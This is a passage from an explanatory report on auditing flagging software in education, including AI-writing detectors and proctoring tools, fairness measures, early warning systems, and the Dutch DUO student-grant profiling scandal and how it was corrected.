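The worked example from the discussion of review rates shows how checking only flagged exams can mislead. Students cheat in 200 of 10,000 exams, and the software flags 650 exams, 160 of them correctly. If reviewers check every flagged exam and no others, they will find only cheating that the software flagged. The software will seem to catch 100 per cent of cases when it catches 80 per cent. The reviewers can calculate precision correctly, but they have no information about the 40 cases the software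 missed.

The remedy is to check a random sample of both flagged and unflagged cases, and then scale up each result. Suppose reviewers examine 800 exams:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All exams | 650 | 9,350 |
| Random sample | 200 | 600 |
| Cheating found in the sample | 49 | 3 |
| Exams that each sampled exam represents | 3.25 | 15.6 |
| Estimated cheating in all exams | 159 | 47 |

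The reviewers would estimate that the software caught 159 of 206 cheats, or 77 per cent, which is close to the truth. They would also estimate that it wrongly flagged about 491 of 9,794 honest exams, a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

The estimate of missed cheating is much less certain, because it depends on only three cases. The real number of missed cheats could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 136, so the software might catch between 54 and 94 per cent of cheats. Measuring rare misses more precisely would take a lot more checking. A university that mainly wants to protect honest students could put most of its effort into the flagged sample, but it shouldn't then advertise how much cheating the software catches.

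The reviewers shouldn't know which exams the software flagged, since a flag could influence their judgement. Watching recordings of students whom nobody suspects is an intrusion, so the university should keep the sample as small as the question allows, remove names and tell students that such checks happen. It would be reasonable to use the results only to measure the software, because disciplining a few randomly chosen students would make the audit look like another form of surveillance.

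Random sampling also makes comparisons between groups more reliable. If instructors check flags on international students more carefully than other flags, they will uncover more cheating among international students even if both groups cheat equally often. A model trained on those records could then learn to flag international students more often, and the next audit would seem to confirm that the model was right.

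### Why a system can pass one fairness test and fail another

Even with perfect records, two reasonable tests of fairness can give opposite results. For example, software might screen two groups of 1,000 students, where 10 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B have the property it is meant to detect. In both groups, it correctly flags 80 per cent of the students with the property and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

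| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Other students | 900 | 700 |
| Other students flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Precision | 47% | 77% |

The software treats the groups equally in one sense, because an innocent student in either group has a 10 per cent risk of being flagged. But more than half of the flags in group A are wrong, compared with about a quarter in group B. The software also flags 17 per cent of group A and 31 per cent of group B, so it fails a test that requires equal flag rates.

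Precision depends on the base rate. If the software is equally accurate in both groups but their base rates differ, its precision must also differ, unless it makes no false flags or no correct ones.

Changing the thresholds could equalise precision, but only by making another measure unequal. To raise group A's precision to 77 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of its true cases, the software would have to cut that group's false positive rate to about 2.6 per cent. An innocent student in group B would then be almost four times as likely to be flagged as one in group A.

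This conflict probably explains part of the pattern in the college predictions. When fewer members of a group graduate, a model with one cut-off for everyone will tend to predict failure for more of them, including some who go on to succeed. These errors can still do harm, and the difference in graduation rates may reflect worse schools or less money. But a college can't remove every gap at once by improving its software, so it has to decide which errors matter most.

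For accusations of cheating, the false positive rate matters most, because an honest student's risk of being flagged shouldn't depend on their group. Reviewers still need to know the precision, or they may treat a flag in group A as stronger evidence than it is. For tutoring and other support, the share of struggling students whom the software misses usually matters more. A school should choose its main measure before it sees the results, or it could report whichever one looks best.

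### Who can run these checks, and what gets in the way?

Software companies are best placed to test their products on a large scale, but they have a reason to publish only flattering results. Jabarian and Imas complain that published accuracy claims are hard to verify, because companies often use private data and report results for only one threshold. They propose routine public audits, like the stress tests that banks undergo. They also suggest that an institution set the highest false positive rate it will accept, such as 0.5 per cent, and then compare how much AI text each product catches at that limit. In their data, only Pangram met that limit and still detected AI text well.

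Outside researchers depend on companies for access to their detectors. GPTZero gave Isley and colleagues free access for their study, but companies can also refuse. Epoch AI had to use Originality.ai's website because Epoch's subscription didn't allow automated testing. The tests of Pangram and GPTZero described here didn't include Turnitin's detector, which many universities use, so the low error rates they found may not apply to it. Companies can also update a detector without notice, so results from testing the June version may not apply to the version a university uses in December.

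Universities and schools have information that outsiders usually lack: their own students' work, the decisions that followed each flag and sometimes details of students' backgrounds. Much of the background information is incomplete, because some disabled students never tell their university about their disability, and some institutions don't record ethnicity or can't lawfully link it to flags. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act now permits some use of sensitive data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

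Chambers and Kelley lacked data on autism, so they used membership of autism forums on Reddit, a discussion site, as a rough sign that a writer was autistic. They compared about 60,000 posts. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from those forums as AI-written, and 1.5 per cent of the others. The gap persisted when they cut longer posts to 300 words. But some people in the autism forums aren't autistic, some autistic people post elsewhere, and some of the posts may in fact have been AI-written. The study gives a reason to test current detectors on autistic students' essays, but it doesn't show how those detectors would perform.

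Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If a college has 40 blind students and the software wrongly flags none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. One or two false flags would make the rate look alarming, even if they happened by chance. Colleges could combine results from several years or institutions if they used the same version and settings. For a very small group, it may be more useful to test the software with a few volunteers and watch what goes wrong. If using a screen reader triggers a flag every time, colleges don't need a statistical test to identify the fault.

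The hardest obstacle to finding errors is that people often can't agree on who cheated. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) examines a Brown University course in which 59 students averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The professor concluded that many had used AI. The correlation between students' two scores was only 0.06, whereas the researchers would have expected about 0.4 to 0.7 if both exams had measured the same ability.

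Widespread cheating could explain this, but so could a final that tested very different knowledge. Topaz and Bahl conclude that it's impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right or whether any particular student cheated. An auditor who treated the professor's suspicion as the correct answer would only be testing whether the software agreed with the professor.

People can know how a text was written and still disagree about whether a flag is wrong. Karr and colleagues had a language model rewrite human-written abstracts from 2013–15 to improve the prose, and the detector Pangram then flagged 64 per cent of them. Flagging such edits would be correct in a course that bans all AI editing, but a false accusation in one that allows students to polish their own work with AI. A university therefore has to define the offence before it can measure the detector's errors.

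When it is unclear whether students cheated, auditors can have two trained reviewers judge each case separately, with "can't tell" as an allowed answer, and record how often they disagree. They can then calculate the error rate twice, counting the uncertain cases first as cheating and then as honest work. The two results give a range for the error rate, which is more useful than a precise figure based on guesses, even if the range is wide.

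### The records a school should keep

None of these checks requires a large research department, but most are impossible if a school keeps only a list of students it punished. Before it deletes old flags, it should calculate the totals for each group. If some groups are so small that the totals could identify a student, it should combine them before publishing anything. At a minimum, the school should record:

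- the product, version, settings and threshold, with the date of every change
- how many students or pieces of work the software examined, including those it didn't flag
- each flag, with its date, type and score
- whether a person reviewed the flag, when they did so and what other evidence they considered
- the reviewer's decision and reasons, with "can't tell" as an option
- any penalty, delay or help that followed, and the result of any appeal
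- for predictions, what eventually happened to each student, whether or not the system flagged them
- the results of random checks on both flagged and unflagged cases, and how the school chose the sample
- relevant group data, where the law allows, in a separate file that reviewers and markers can't open

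## How can errors and bias be corrected once they are found?

An institution that finds a fault has to correct the harmed student's record, the system that caused the fault and the past decisions that the system influenced. Correcting past decisions is usually the hardest. The Dutch government expects to be correcting decisions until 2030 after a scandal over student grants.

### Repair everything the flag touched

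When an institution clears a student, it should restore the mark and erase the finding. But by then a lecturer may have mentioned the case to a colleague, a scholarship committee may have seen a zero, or the student may have missed a work placement.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that corrects or erases personal data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty probably doesn't cover the university's own staff, whose opinion often matters most to the student. A university that logs who opens each flag can easily tell those staff too. They may still remember the flag, so someone else should re-mark any work they graded after seeing it.

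The university should also remove the false finding from any data that the developer will use to train the next model.

A student whom an early warning system overlooked may need tutoring or a chance to repeat the course, even though there is no finding to erase.

### Raise the threshold

The simplest technical fix is to require a higher score before the software raises a flag. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay and 500 of them used AI in a way the course forbids. These invented figures show what might happen at three thresholds:

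| Threshold | Honest students flagged | Cases caught | Cases missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 190 | 450 | 50 | 70% |
| 50% | 57 | 375 | 125 | 87% |
| 80% | 19 | 250 | 250 | 93% |

Raising the threshold from 20 to 50 per cent prevents false flags for 133 honest students but leaves 75 more cases undetected. Raising it again to 80 per cent prevents only 38 more false flags and leaves another 125 cases undetected. The second change makes sense only if a false flag is more than about three times as bad as a missed case.

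A higher threshold doesn't help an honest student with an extreme score, such as Orion Newby, whose essay scored 100 per cent. It may also leave one group several times as likely as another to be falsely flagged, even if the rate falls for both.

A school may want to lower the threshold of an early warning system so that it misses fewer struggling students, but the same number of tutors must then help more people.

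### Set separate thresholds for different groups

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest native speakers and 4 per cent of honest students writing in a second language. The university could raise the threshold for second-language writers until their false-flag rate is also 1 per cent. Among 1,000 honest students in that group, false flags would fall from 40 to 10. But the university could then treat two students with the same score differently, and the detector would be more likely to miss second-language writers who did use AI.

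Supporters of separate thresholds argue that fairness means giving honest students the same risk of a false accusation. Opponents argue that it means applying the same rule to everyone, and discrimination law often supports their position. EU law allows very few exceptions to its ban on direct ethnic discrimination. In the United States, Congress banned separate cut-offs by race in employment tests in 1991, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions would make a racial threshold hard for a school to defend. These rules weren't written for cheating detectors, and first language is only indirectly linked to ethnicity or national origin, so the legality of separate thresholds based on first language is uncertain.

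Disability is different because British law allows organisations to treat disabled people more favourably. A university can therefore switch off a gaze flag for a blind student.

A safer approach is to use one threshold for everyone and set it high enough to protect the worst-affected group. Staff then don't need to know which group a student belongs to, but the software misses more cases in every group. If it no longer catches enough cases to be useful, the university should stop using it.

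### Remove an input or retrain the model

A developer can also remove an input, such as family income, refit the model and compare the errors. Removing an informative input makes the model less accurate. The bias may also remain, because other inputs can act as proxies, meaning neutral-looking facts closely linked to a protected characteristic.

The risk profile at DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, used only age, type of education and distance from the parents' address, not nationality or ethnicity. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) sorted students from 2014 into three clusters by these three characteristics in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*. In one cluster, an estimated 41 per cent of students had a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe), and the profile rated half the cluster high-risk. In another, an estimated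 10 per cent had such a background, and the profile rated 3 per cent of the cluster high-risk.

A developer should check how much accuracy and how much bias each input adds. DUO could have dropped two of its three inputs with little loss of accuracy. The Dutch education ministry told parliament that age and type of education were poor predictors of misuse (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). Distance had some predictive value, but only in certain ranges and only for students in higher education.

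Retraining a model on better examples can correct errors that come from its data. The developer has to collect those examples and audit the new model, which may make new mistakes. Past cases are poor training examples if biased checks produced them. In its *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), the ministry describes a shortage of clean, reliable data as an obstacle to validating a new risk model for DUO.

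Universities usually can't retrain a commercial product, but they can report the fault, switch off the affected feature or withdraw the tool. Withdrawing it stops the software's errors, but lecturers will still wrongly suspect some students. Replacing a risk profile with random checks gives everyone the same chance of selection. Random checks find less misuse than a good profile would and bother more honest people, but no one had shown that the profile used by DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, was a good one.

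### How DUO chose whom to visit

In 2009, Dutch media and members of parliament raised concerns that students were claiming the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. DUO ran pilot checks and introduced its risk profile nationally in 2012. The profile gave each student between 0 and 180 points, with more points for those who were young, in vocational education or registered close to their parents.

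The score alone didn't cost anyone money. DUO employees worked down the list and decided which students to investigate. Inspectors from an outside firm then visited the students' addresses or questioned neighbours, and DUO staff read the inspectors' reports before demanding repayment or imposing a fine.

The first of these human steps made the bias worse. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used national statistics on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. These are its main results for 2014:

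| What happened to the student | Rate for students with a non-European background, relative to students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rated them high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Even among students the profile rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. The auditors found no evidence of deliberate prejudice by individual employees. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which excluded student halls from visits and treated living with relatives or in a crowded home as a reason to investigate. But students living with relatives other than their parents were entitled to the higher grant, so someone renting a room in an aunt's small flat could look suspicious without breaking any rule.

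A home visit could clear a student but couldn't correct how DUO selected students, because inspectors never saw those DUO had passed over. DUO found misuse after roughly a third of about 26,800 visits.

Judging by the audit's figures, visits to students with a non-European background appear to have led to a finding of misuse more often than visits to other students. These students may have broken the rules more often, or inspectors may have accepted weaker evidence against them. Algorithm Audit couldn't tell, because the random sample was too small and the auditors had no way to test the visits themselves for bias.

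### How the bias came to light

Lawyers noticed that almost all the students they represented against DUO had a migration background. In June 2023, journalists from the Higher Education Press Agency, Investico, NOS op 3 and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation. According to Punt.'s *Door DUO gediscrimineerde studenten krijgen schadevergoeding tot 2.000 euro* (2026), 97 per cent of the students in the court cases had a migration background, and DUO had lost a quarter of the cases.

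DUO first responded that its algorithm didn't use ethnicity or nationality, according to Rijksoverheid's *Brief over de disproportionele vertegenwoordiging van studenten met een migratieachtergrond* (2023). This was true but didn't explain the results. By the end of the month, DUO had replaced the profile with random checks.

The ministry then hired the accounting firm PwC, which interviewed 52 current and former staff and studied about 3,500 documents. PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) found that DUO had based the profile on practical experience and never formally validated it. A few employees handled every critical step with little internal checking, and PwC couldn't reproduce their selections. DUO's annual reports on the checks were mainly about money.

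DUO and the ministry failed to act properly on warnings between 2010 and 2022. DUO also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and a later analysis of those samples showed that the criteria were weak. DUO could have found much of the problem years earlier by analysing its own data.

In March 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority also investigated and found that the criteria were based on "experience and common sense".

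### How the Dutch government is repaying students

In October 2024 a Dutch court annulled one of DUO's decisions. It held that DUO couldn't use the evidence from its investigation because it had selected the student through a discriminatory process, and DUO had no other evidence.

Two weeks later the government announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the profile between 2012 and June 2023. This covered about 10,000 students, according to Ministerie van OCW (2024). At that point about 80 cases were still open, and the government had received only 23 requests to reopen closed cases. If it had waited for students to come forward, it might have repaid very few of them.

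Some of the 10,000 had broken the rules. The government accepted that it would repay them too, because it had no lawful evidence that distinguished them from the others.

In April 2026 it added compensation, which Ministerie van OCW (2026) describes. About 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty will be offered €500. The 10,000 who had to pay will be offered €2,000 plus interest, or can ask for an individual assessment of their losses, which may result in a smaller payment. DUO will contact both groups. Up to 4,000 students visited during the pilots between 2009 and 2012 have to come forward themselves, because DUO's records of them are incomplete.

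DUO made the first repayments in September 2025, but missing or outdated contact details have made some students hard to reach. It expects to finish reversing its decisions in 2028 and paying compensation in 2030. The budget for both is €141 million, of which about €54 million is for administration. DUO is handling the claims itself, and some students doubt that it will be objective. The government has set aside €4 million for independent legal help.

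DUO has also tested a milder check that asks randomly chosen students for proof of address, such as a rental contract. The ministry still wants a new risk model. But a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government in June 2026 to stop data-driven profiling, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026).

### England's exam grades in 2020

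England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers instead submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, used a statistical model to estimate how many of each grade a school should receive, based on the school's recent results and its current pupils' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. A strong pupil could therefore miss out on a top grade if their school had rarely achieved them. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which were usually more generous, and this tended to help private schools.

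The model lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' A-level grades. Outsiders had raised concerns before the results came out. The Royal Statistical Society offered experts in April but objected to the confidentiality terms, and a parliamentary committee warned about possible bias in July. Ofqual had compared average results across large groups and found no broad bias, but that comparison couldn't show whether an individual pupil's grade was right.

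Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August, and many protested. Four days later, the government let every pupil have the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Nobody had to apply for the change, but some pupils had already lost university places and had to wait a year. The share of A-level grades that were A or A* rose from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent in 2020. Teachers' predictions could also be biased.

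### Australian Catholic University's detector

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of academic misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents that the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025. The university called these figures substantially overstated and said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, which would be around 1,500 if the ABC's total is right. The share dismissed isn't the AI detector's error rate, because some referrals didn't come from the detector and a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was too weak.

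Students described having to hand over notes and internet search histories to prove their innocence, and some waited months for a decision. One final-year nursing student believed her withheld results had hurt her chances of a graduate job.

The university stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after concluding that it was ineffective. The university said it dismissed any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. There seems to be no public record of a wider search for students it had already penalised.

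### Who noticed, and who had to ask?

| | DUO | England | Australian Catholic University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who exposed the fault | Lawyers and journalists | Outside experts, schools and pupils | The university, by its own account |
| How long the system ran | 11 years, plus pilots | Four days after A-level results | At most two years |
| What internal review did | Staff selection increased the bias | Group averages hid individual errors | Investigators dismissed about a quarter of referrals |
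| Who received a correction | Students DUO could identify, and others on request | Everyone, automatically | Students whose only evidence was a detector report |

English pupils could compare their results with their teachers' predictions on the same day, but a Dutch student visited by an inspector had no way of knowing who else had been visited. In 11 years of objections and appeals, PwC found only two cases that raised concerns about profiling. Algorithm Audit found that DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so a fair appeals process can exist alongside a discriminatory selection process. Lawyers noticed the pattern because they saw many cases together. A university could detect such patterns by having one office examine all flags and appeals.

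England also corrected its grades quickly because it already had the teachers' grades on file. If instructors record a mark before they open a detector's report, a university could restore that mark just as quickly. DUO had no comparable record, and nobody could establish years later where a student had really lived.

### A correction procedure for a university

The university should appoint someone outside the departments that use the software and give them the power to suspend it. Students, staff and the software company should be able to report faults to this person. After a credible report, the university should pause penalties based on that type of flag and release any marks it is withholding.

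It should suspend a tool used for accusations if any of these is true:

- The tool exceeds the university's limit for false flags in a test on work known to be honest.
- Staff can reproduce a serious fault, such as the software failing to detect a clearly visible face.
- A check of the software's errors confirms that honest students in one group face a substantially higher risk of a false flag.
- The company has changed the model and nobody has tested the new version.
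- The university can't show that a person examines the evidence before a flag leads to a penalty.

The university should set the limit for false flags before the test. For example, it might accept a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent and test the detector on 1,000 essays written before ChatGPT was released, each by a different student. It would expect five false flags at that rate, and could suspend the tool if it found ten or more. A detector that just met the limit would fail this test only about 3 per cent of the time. A detector with a true rate of 1.5 per cent would fail about 93 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 1 per cent would fail only a little over half the time, so the university would need a larger sample to detect such small excesses reliably.

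PwC's test for bias in DUO's selection process could help the university decide when to investigate a gap between groups. PwC treated selection as biased if the majority's chance of being selected was below 80 per cent of the minority's, a rule of thumb from American employment practice. By Algorithm Audit's figures, Dutch-origin students were 50 per cent as likely as students with a non-European background to be rated high-risk, and about 16 per cent as likely to be selected by staff. A ratio below 80 per cent doesn't prove that the flags are wrong.

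After suspending a tool, the university should:

1. List every student flagged by the same version and settings, including those who have graduated.
2. Reverse any penalty that rested only on the faulty flag, even if the student didn't appeal.
3. Ask someone new to reconsider cases with independent evidence, without showing them the flag.
4. Contact each affected student, explain the error and confirm what the university has corrected and whom it has told.
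5. Refund costs such as fees for a repeated course, offer a fixed sum for the distress and let students claim larger losses individually.
6. Bring the tool back only after it passes a new test on different work, and publish the result.

Reversing penalties will clear some students who did cheat, as happened in the Netherlands. A university can limit this by requiring independent evidence for every penalty from the start, since a finding based on that evidence may still be valid if the software proves faulty.

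Suspending a support or safety tool needs more care, because students may lose help they depend on. If an early warning system overlooks disabled students, the university should first have tutors contact all of them, then repair or replace the model. A self-harm monitor that raises too many false alarms may need to keep running while trained staff check every alert, but the school can immediately stop it sending alerts straight to the police.

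## Is profiling acceptable when few flags are reviewed?

Profiling with little human review is easiest to defend when a flag leads only to an offer of help that the student can ignore, and hardest when it leads to an accusation. People who disagree about the cases in between often disagree about what review is for. Some think an institution owes review to every student it accuses. Others think staff time is scarce and should go to reviewing flags where mistakes do the most damage, or doubt that review works at all. Whether profiling is acceptable also depends on whether flags do any good, and there is less evidence that they do than the popularity of these systems suggests.

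### Must a person examine every flag?

Rutgers asks instructors to review every proctoring flag before they report a student, and ProctorU now has two people confirm suspicious behaviour before the instructor gets a report. Both practices fit the view that no flag may count against a student until a person has examined it.

An accusation of cheating is a claim about what a student did, and someone should be answerable for making it, even if people are no more accurate than software. A person can also learn things the software has no data on, for example that a student reads questions aloud because of a disability.

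The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued against a general right to a human decision. If software makes fewer mistakes than people do, requiring a human decision could leave more students wrongly accused. This objection is serious where a person replaces the software, as in marking. It is much weaker for cheating flags, because the reviewer comes after the software and can only drop accusations. However, reviewing flags takes staff time and lets some students who cheated escape.

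A better objection is that review protects students less than it seems to, since Duolingo's proctors upheld 29 per cent of fake flags even under stricter guidelines. Supporters can accept this and still call review necessary, though not sufficient. They do need to define "count against", because a suspicion rating can influence marking even if nobody has reviewed it. The rule therefore works only if the software hides unreviewed flags from whoever marks the work.

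### Should review depend on the consequence?

Another view is that an unreviewed hint is harmless and an unreviewed accusation is not, so staff should save their time for flags with serious consequences. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* argues for something close to this. Its model used the first eight weeks of course activity, such as assignments submitted and days spent watching course videos, to predict which of 52 students would behave suspiciously in the final exam. The results depended on the cut-off:

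| Cut-off | Students flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35 | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 74% |
| 0.60 | 15 | 12 | 3 | 80% |

A flag counts as "correct" here if the student later did something like leaving the exam window, even if nobody proved cheating. The paper suggests that a low cut-off may suit reminders and study support but not discipline. It recommends keeping the scores out of grading and misconduct records, and still having instructors consider each flag in context.

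Matching the amount of review to a flag's consequences is a sensible use of limited time, but those consequences can change after the software raises the flag. An instructor who sends a student a friendly reminder because of a flag in week eight may remember it, and suspect cheating, when the student does surprisingly well in the exam. The approach therefore needs a firm barrier between support data and discipline, so that flags nobody has reviewed are not used as evidence of misconduct.

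It also overlooks students who get no flag. If a school gives tutoring only to flagged students, the others go without it, and nobody reviews that outcome.

### Deterrence, and the comparison with teachers

Some instructors argue that proctoring software deters cheating even if nobody reads its flags. In the earlier worked example, the software flagged 80 per cent of cheats and people reviewed 11 per cent of flags, so a cheat had about a 9 per cent chance of being flagged and reviewed by a person. A student who risks expulsion might well take that seriously.

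Deterrence may justify recording exams, but it doesn't justify keeping a list of suspected students that nobody intends to check. Students are deterred by the chance that someone will watch the recording, and they can't see whether the software flagged them. A university could record exams, announce that staff will check some of the recordings, and delete the rest unwatched. If it uses flags to choose which recordings to check, it can delete the unreviewed flags too.

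A different defence is that teachers are biased too, so an unreviewed flag may be no worse than a teacher's hunch. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Mia Townsend, a Black student at a high school near Milwaukee, describes teachers making racist remarks to pupils. Her counsellor declined to recommend her for advanced classes because her grades had slipped, but she took two and was enjoying them. The Dutch student-grant checks are stronger evidence, because the staff who chose whom to visit greatly widened the gap that the risk profile had created.

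This is a good reason not to assume that human judgement is safe, but it doesn't show that unreviewed flags are acceptable. Schools rarely replace the teacher with software. They give the flag to the teacher, who may take it as confirming a prejudice, and in the Dutch case the software's bias and the human bias compounded. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in every school that uses it. Software can leave a complete record of its scores, which makes its bias easier to measure than a teacher's, but this helps only if institutions audit those records.

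### Do oversight rules protect bad tools?

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, research suggests that people can't do the checking these policies ask of them. Second, promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool that is faulty or that it shouldn't use at all. When the tool does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was meant to catch the error.

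Green similarly said that the people who oversee Google's spam filtering work on a tight schedule and have many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

His criticism fits exam proctoring well. The company leaves decisions to the university, the university leaves them to instructors, and instructors open perhaps a tenth of the flags. All three can truthfully say that people make the decisions. Many universities might never have bought software whose flags are so often wrong if they couldn't say this.

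Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have to review and democratically approve the plan. A university could adapt this by testing whether ordinary instructors catch planted errors in the time they really have, publishing the result, and letting a body that includes elected students decide whether to go ahead.

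People may still be able to do the checking. Duolingo's proctors rejected many more fake flags after the company rewrote its guidelines, so the quality of review depends partly on how an institution organises it. Institutional oversight can also fail, since a committee may approve a system it doesn't understand, and a majority may approve one that mostly burdens a minority. But Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on institutions. At present, universities usually promise review and learn how much of it happens only if an auditor asks.

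His critique matters less for a study hint, because nobody relies on review to make the hint safe. The main question about a hint is whether it, or the support that follows it, helps.

### Did Wisconsin's flags help pupils?

By 2015 more than half of American public schools had an early warning system. Perdomo and colleagues ran the first large study of such a system's long-term effects, covering about 215,000 pupils whom Wisconsin's system had scored in eighth grade.

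The system ranked pupils fairly well. Given one random pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, it would score the first higher about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But its scores were too pessimistic, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance of graduating on time was 80 per cent, White pupils scored about 35 out of 100 and non-White pupils about 60. The system could therefore rank White pupils as higher risk than non-White pupils whose actual risk was the same.

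The researchers tested whether the labels helped with a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The system labelled a pupil high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 points, was below 78.5. Pupils just either side of that line were nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates probably came from the label and any help that followed it.

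The estimated gain of about 5 percentage points from a high-risk label instead of a moderate one comes from comparing the 1,888 pupils within one point of the line. The 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero, but the 75 per cent interval runs from 0.8 to 8.7 points. The estimated effect of a moderate-risk label instead of a low-risk one was smaller, at 2.2 points, and could also be zero.

Even the 5 points may overstate the system's overall benefit to Wisconsin. If counsellors had a fixed amount of time, helping pupils just below the line may have taken time away from pupils just above it. The comparison would then count the harm to pupils above the line as part of the benefit to those below it.

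### Whose labels were wrong?

The Markup reports that the system's predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils. The three-quarters figure must refer to pupils rated high-risk, since nearly all of those rated low-risk graduated on time. In Perdomo and colleagues' data, a similar share of high-risk pupils, 70 per cent, graduated on time.

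The cut-off causes part of this error rate. A pupil with a 70 per cent chance of graduating would count as high-risk even if the score were perfectly accurate, and most such pupils would graduate. The label is a good reason to check on a pupil, but it is badly misleading if a teacher takes it to mean that the pupil will drop out.

The racial pattern is probably compatible with the finding that scores were most pessimistic for White pupils, because the two findings describe different groups. At any given score, White pupils graduated more often, so a low score was more misleading for them. But the system rated a smaller share of White pupils high-risk, so a Black graduate could still be more likely than a White graduate to have been labelled high-risk. This conflict between measures of fairness arises whenever groups have different base rates.

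Schools lost access to the scores on 12 October 2023, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, and in August 2026 the system's future was still under evaluation. In a letter to districts, the department described the change as a pause to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs.

### Why the school's details were almost enough

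Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on facts about each pupil and their surroundings, and another only on facts about the school and district, such as the size of the year group, average maths results and local income. They used each model to pick the 11 per cent of pupils with the worst predicted prospects from about 40,000 not used in training. Of the pupils picked using individual data, 61 per cent graduated on time, compared with 68 per cent of those picked using only school and district data.

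The gap is small because Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income. Once a model includes which school a pupil attends, adding race, gender and test scores does little to improve its predictions. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

The researchers argue that support which adds about 5 percentage points to a pupil's chance of graduating would do as much good in either group, since neither group was close to certain to graduate. That is plausible, but it assumes the support works equally well for both. Of every 100 pupils chosen using the individual model, 39 didn't graduate on time, compared with 32 using the school-level model. If support mostly helps pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, using the individual model would get it to about a fifth more of them.

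Targeting schools would also neglect struggling pupils in successful ones. About 10 per cent of the test pupils had less than a 90 per cent chance of graduating according to the individual model, but the school-level model didn't flag them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these pupils attend better-resourced schools whose staff have more time for them. They also warn against applying the result to places with a very different geography, such as New York City.

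In return, the state would need far less personal data and would not label any pupil. It could also pay for things that help a whole school, such as smaller classes. If the state can do nearly as well without profiling individuals, it needs a good reason to profile them.

### Trials of support based on predictions

*Scalable Early Warning Systems for School Dropout Prevention*, by Haimovich, Vazquez and Adelman, reports a modest benefit in the largest trial, a randomised one with about 4,000 schools in Guatemala, where nearly 40 per cent of sixth-graders drop out before completing ninth grade. Assigning a school to the programme cut dropout between primary and lower secondary school by 1.3 percentage points, or 4 per cent. Where the programme actually took place, the estimated reduction was 3 points, or 9 per cent. The programme cost less than US$3 per student or, by the smaller estimate,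 at most about $230 for each extra pupil who stayed in school.

American results are weaker. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an early warning system in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, the schools that used it had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Many of the schools struggled to put it into practice.

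The best evidence from universities is a randomised trial reported in *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020). It involved students at the Open University, a British distance-learning university, whose predicted chance of completing was between 31 and 40 per cent. Students who received motivational contact were significantly more likely to stay on, according to *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025).

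The Open University's *Using predictive learning analytics to improve student retention* makes the broader claim that student retention averaged 56 per cent for teachers who used its prediction platform regularly and 48 per cent for those who used it little or not at all. This is much weaker evidence, because teachers who log in often may be more attentive in other ways.

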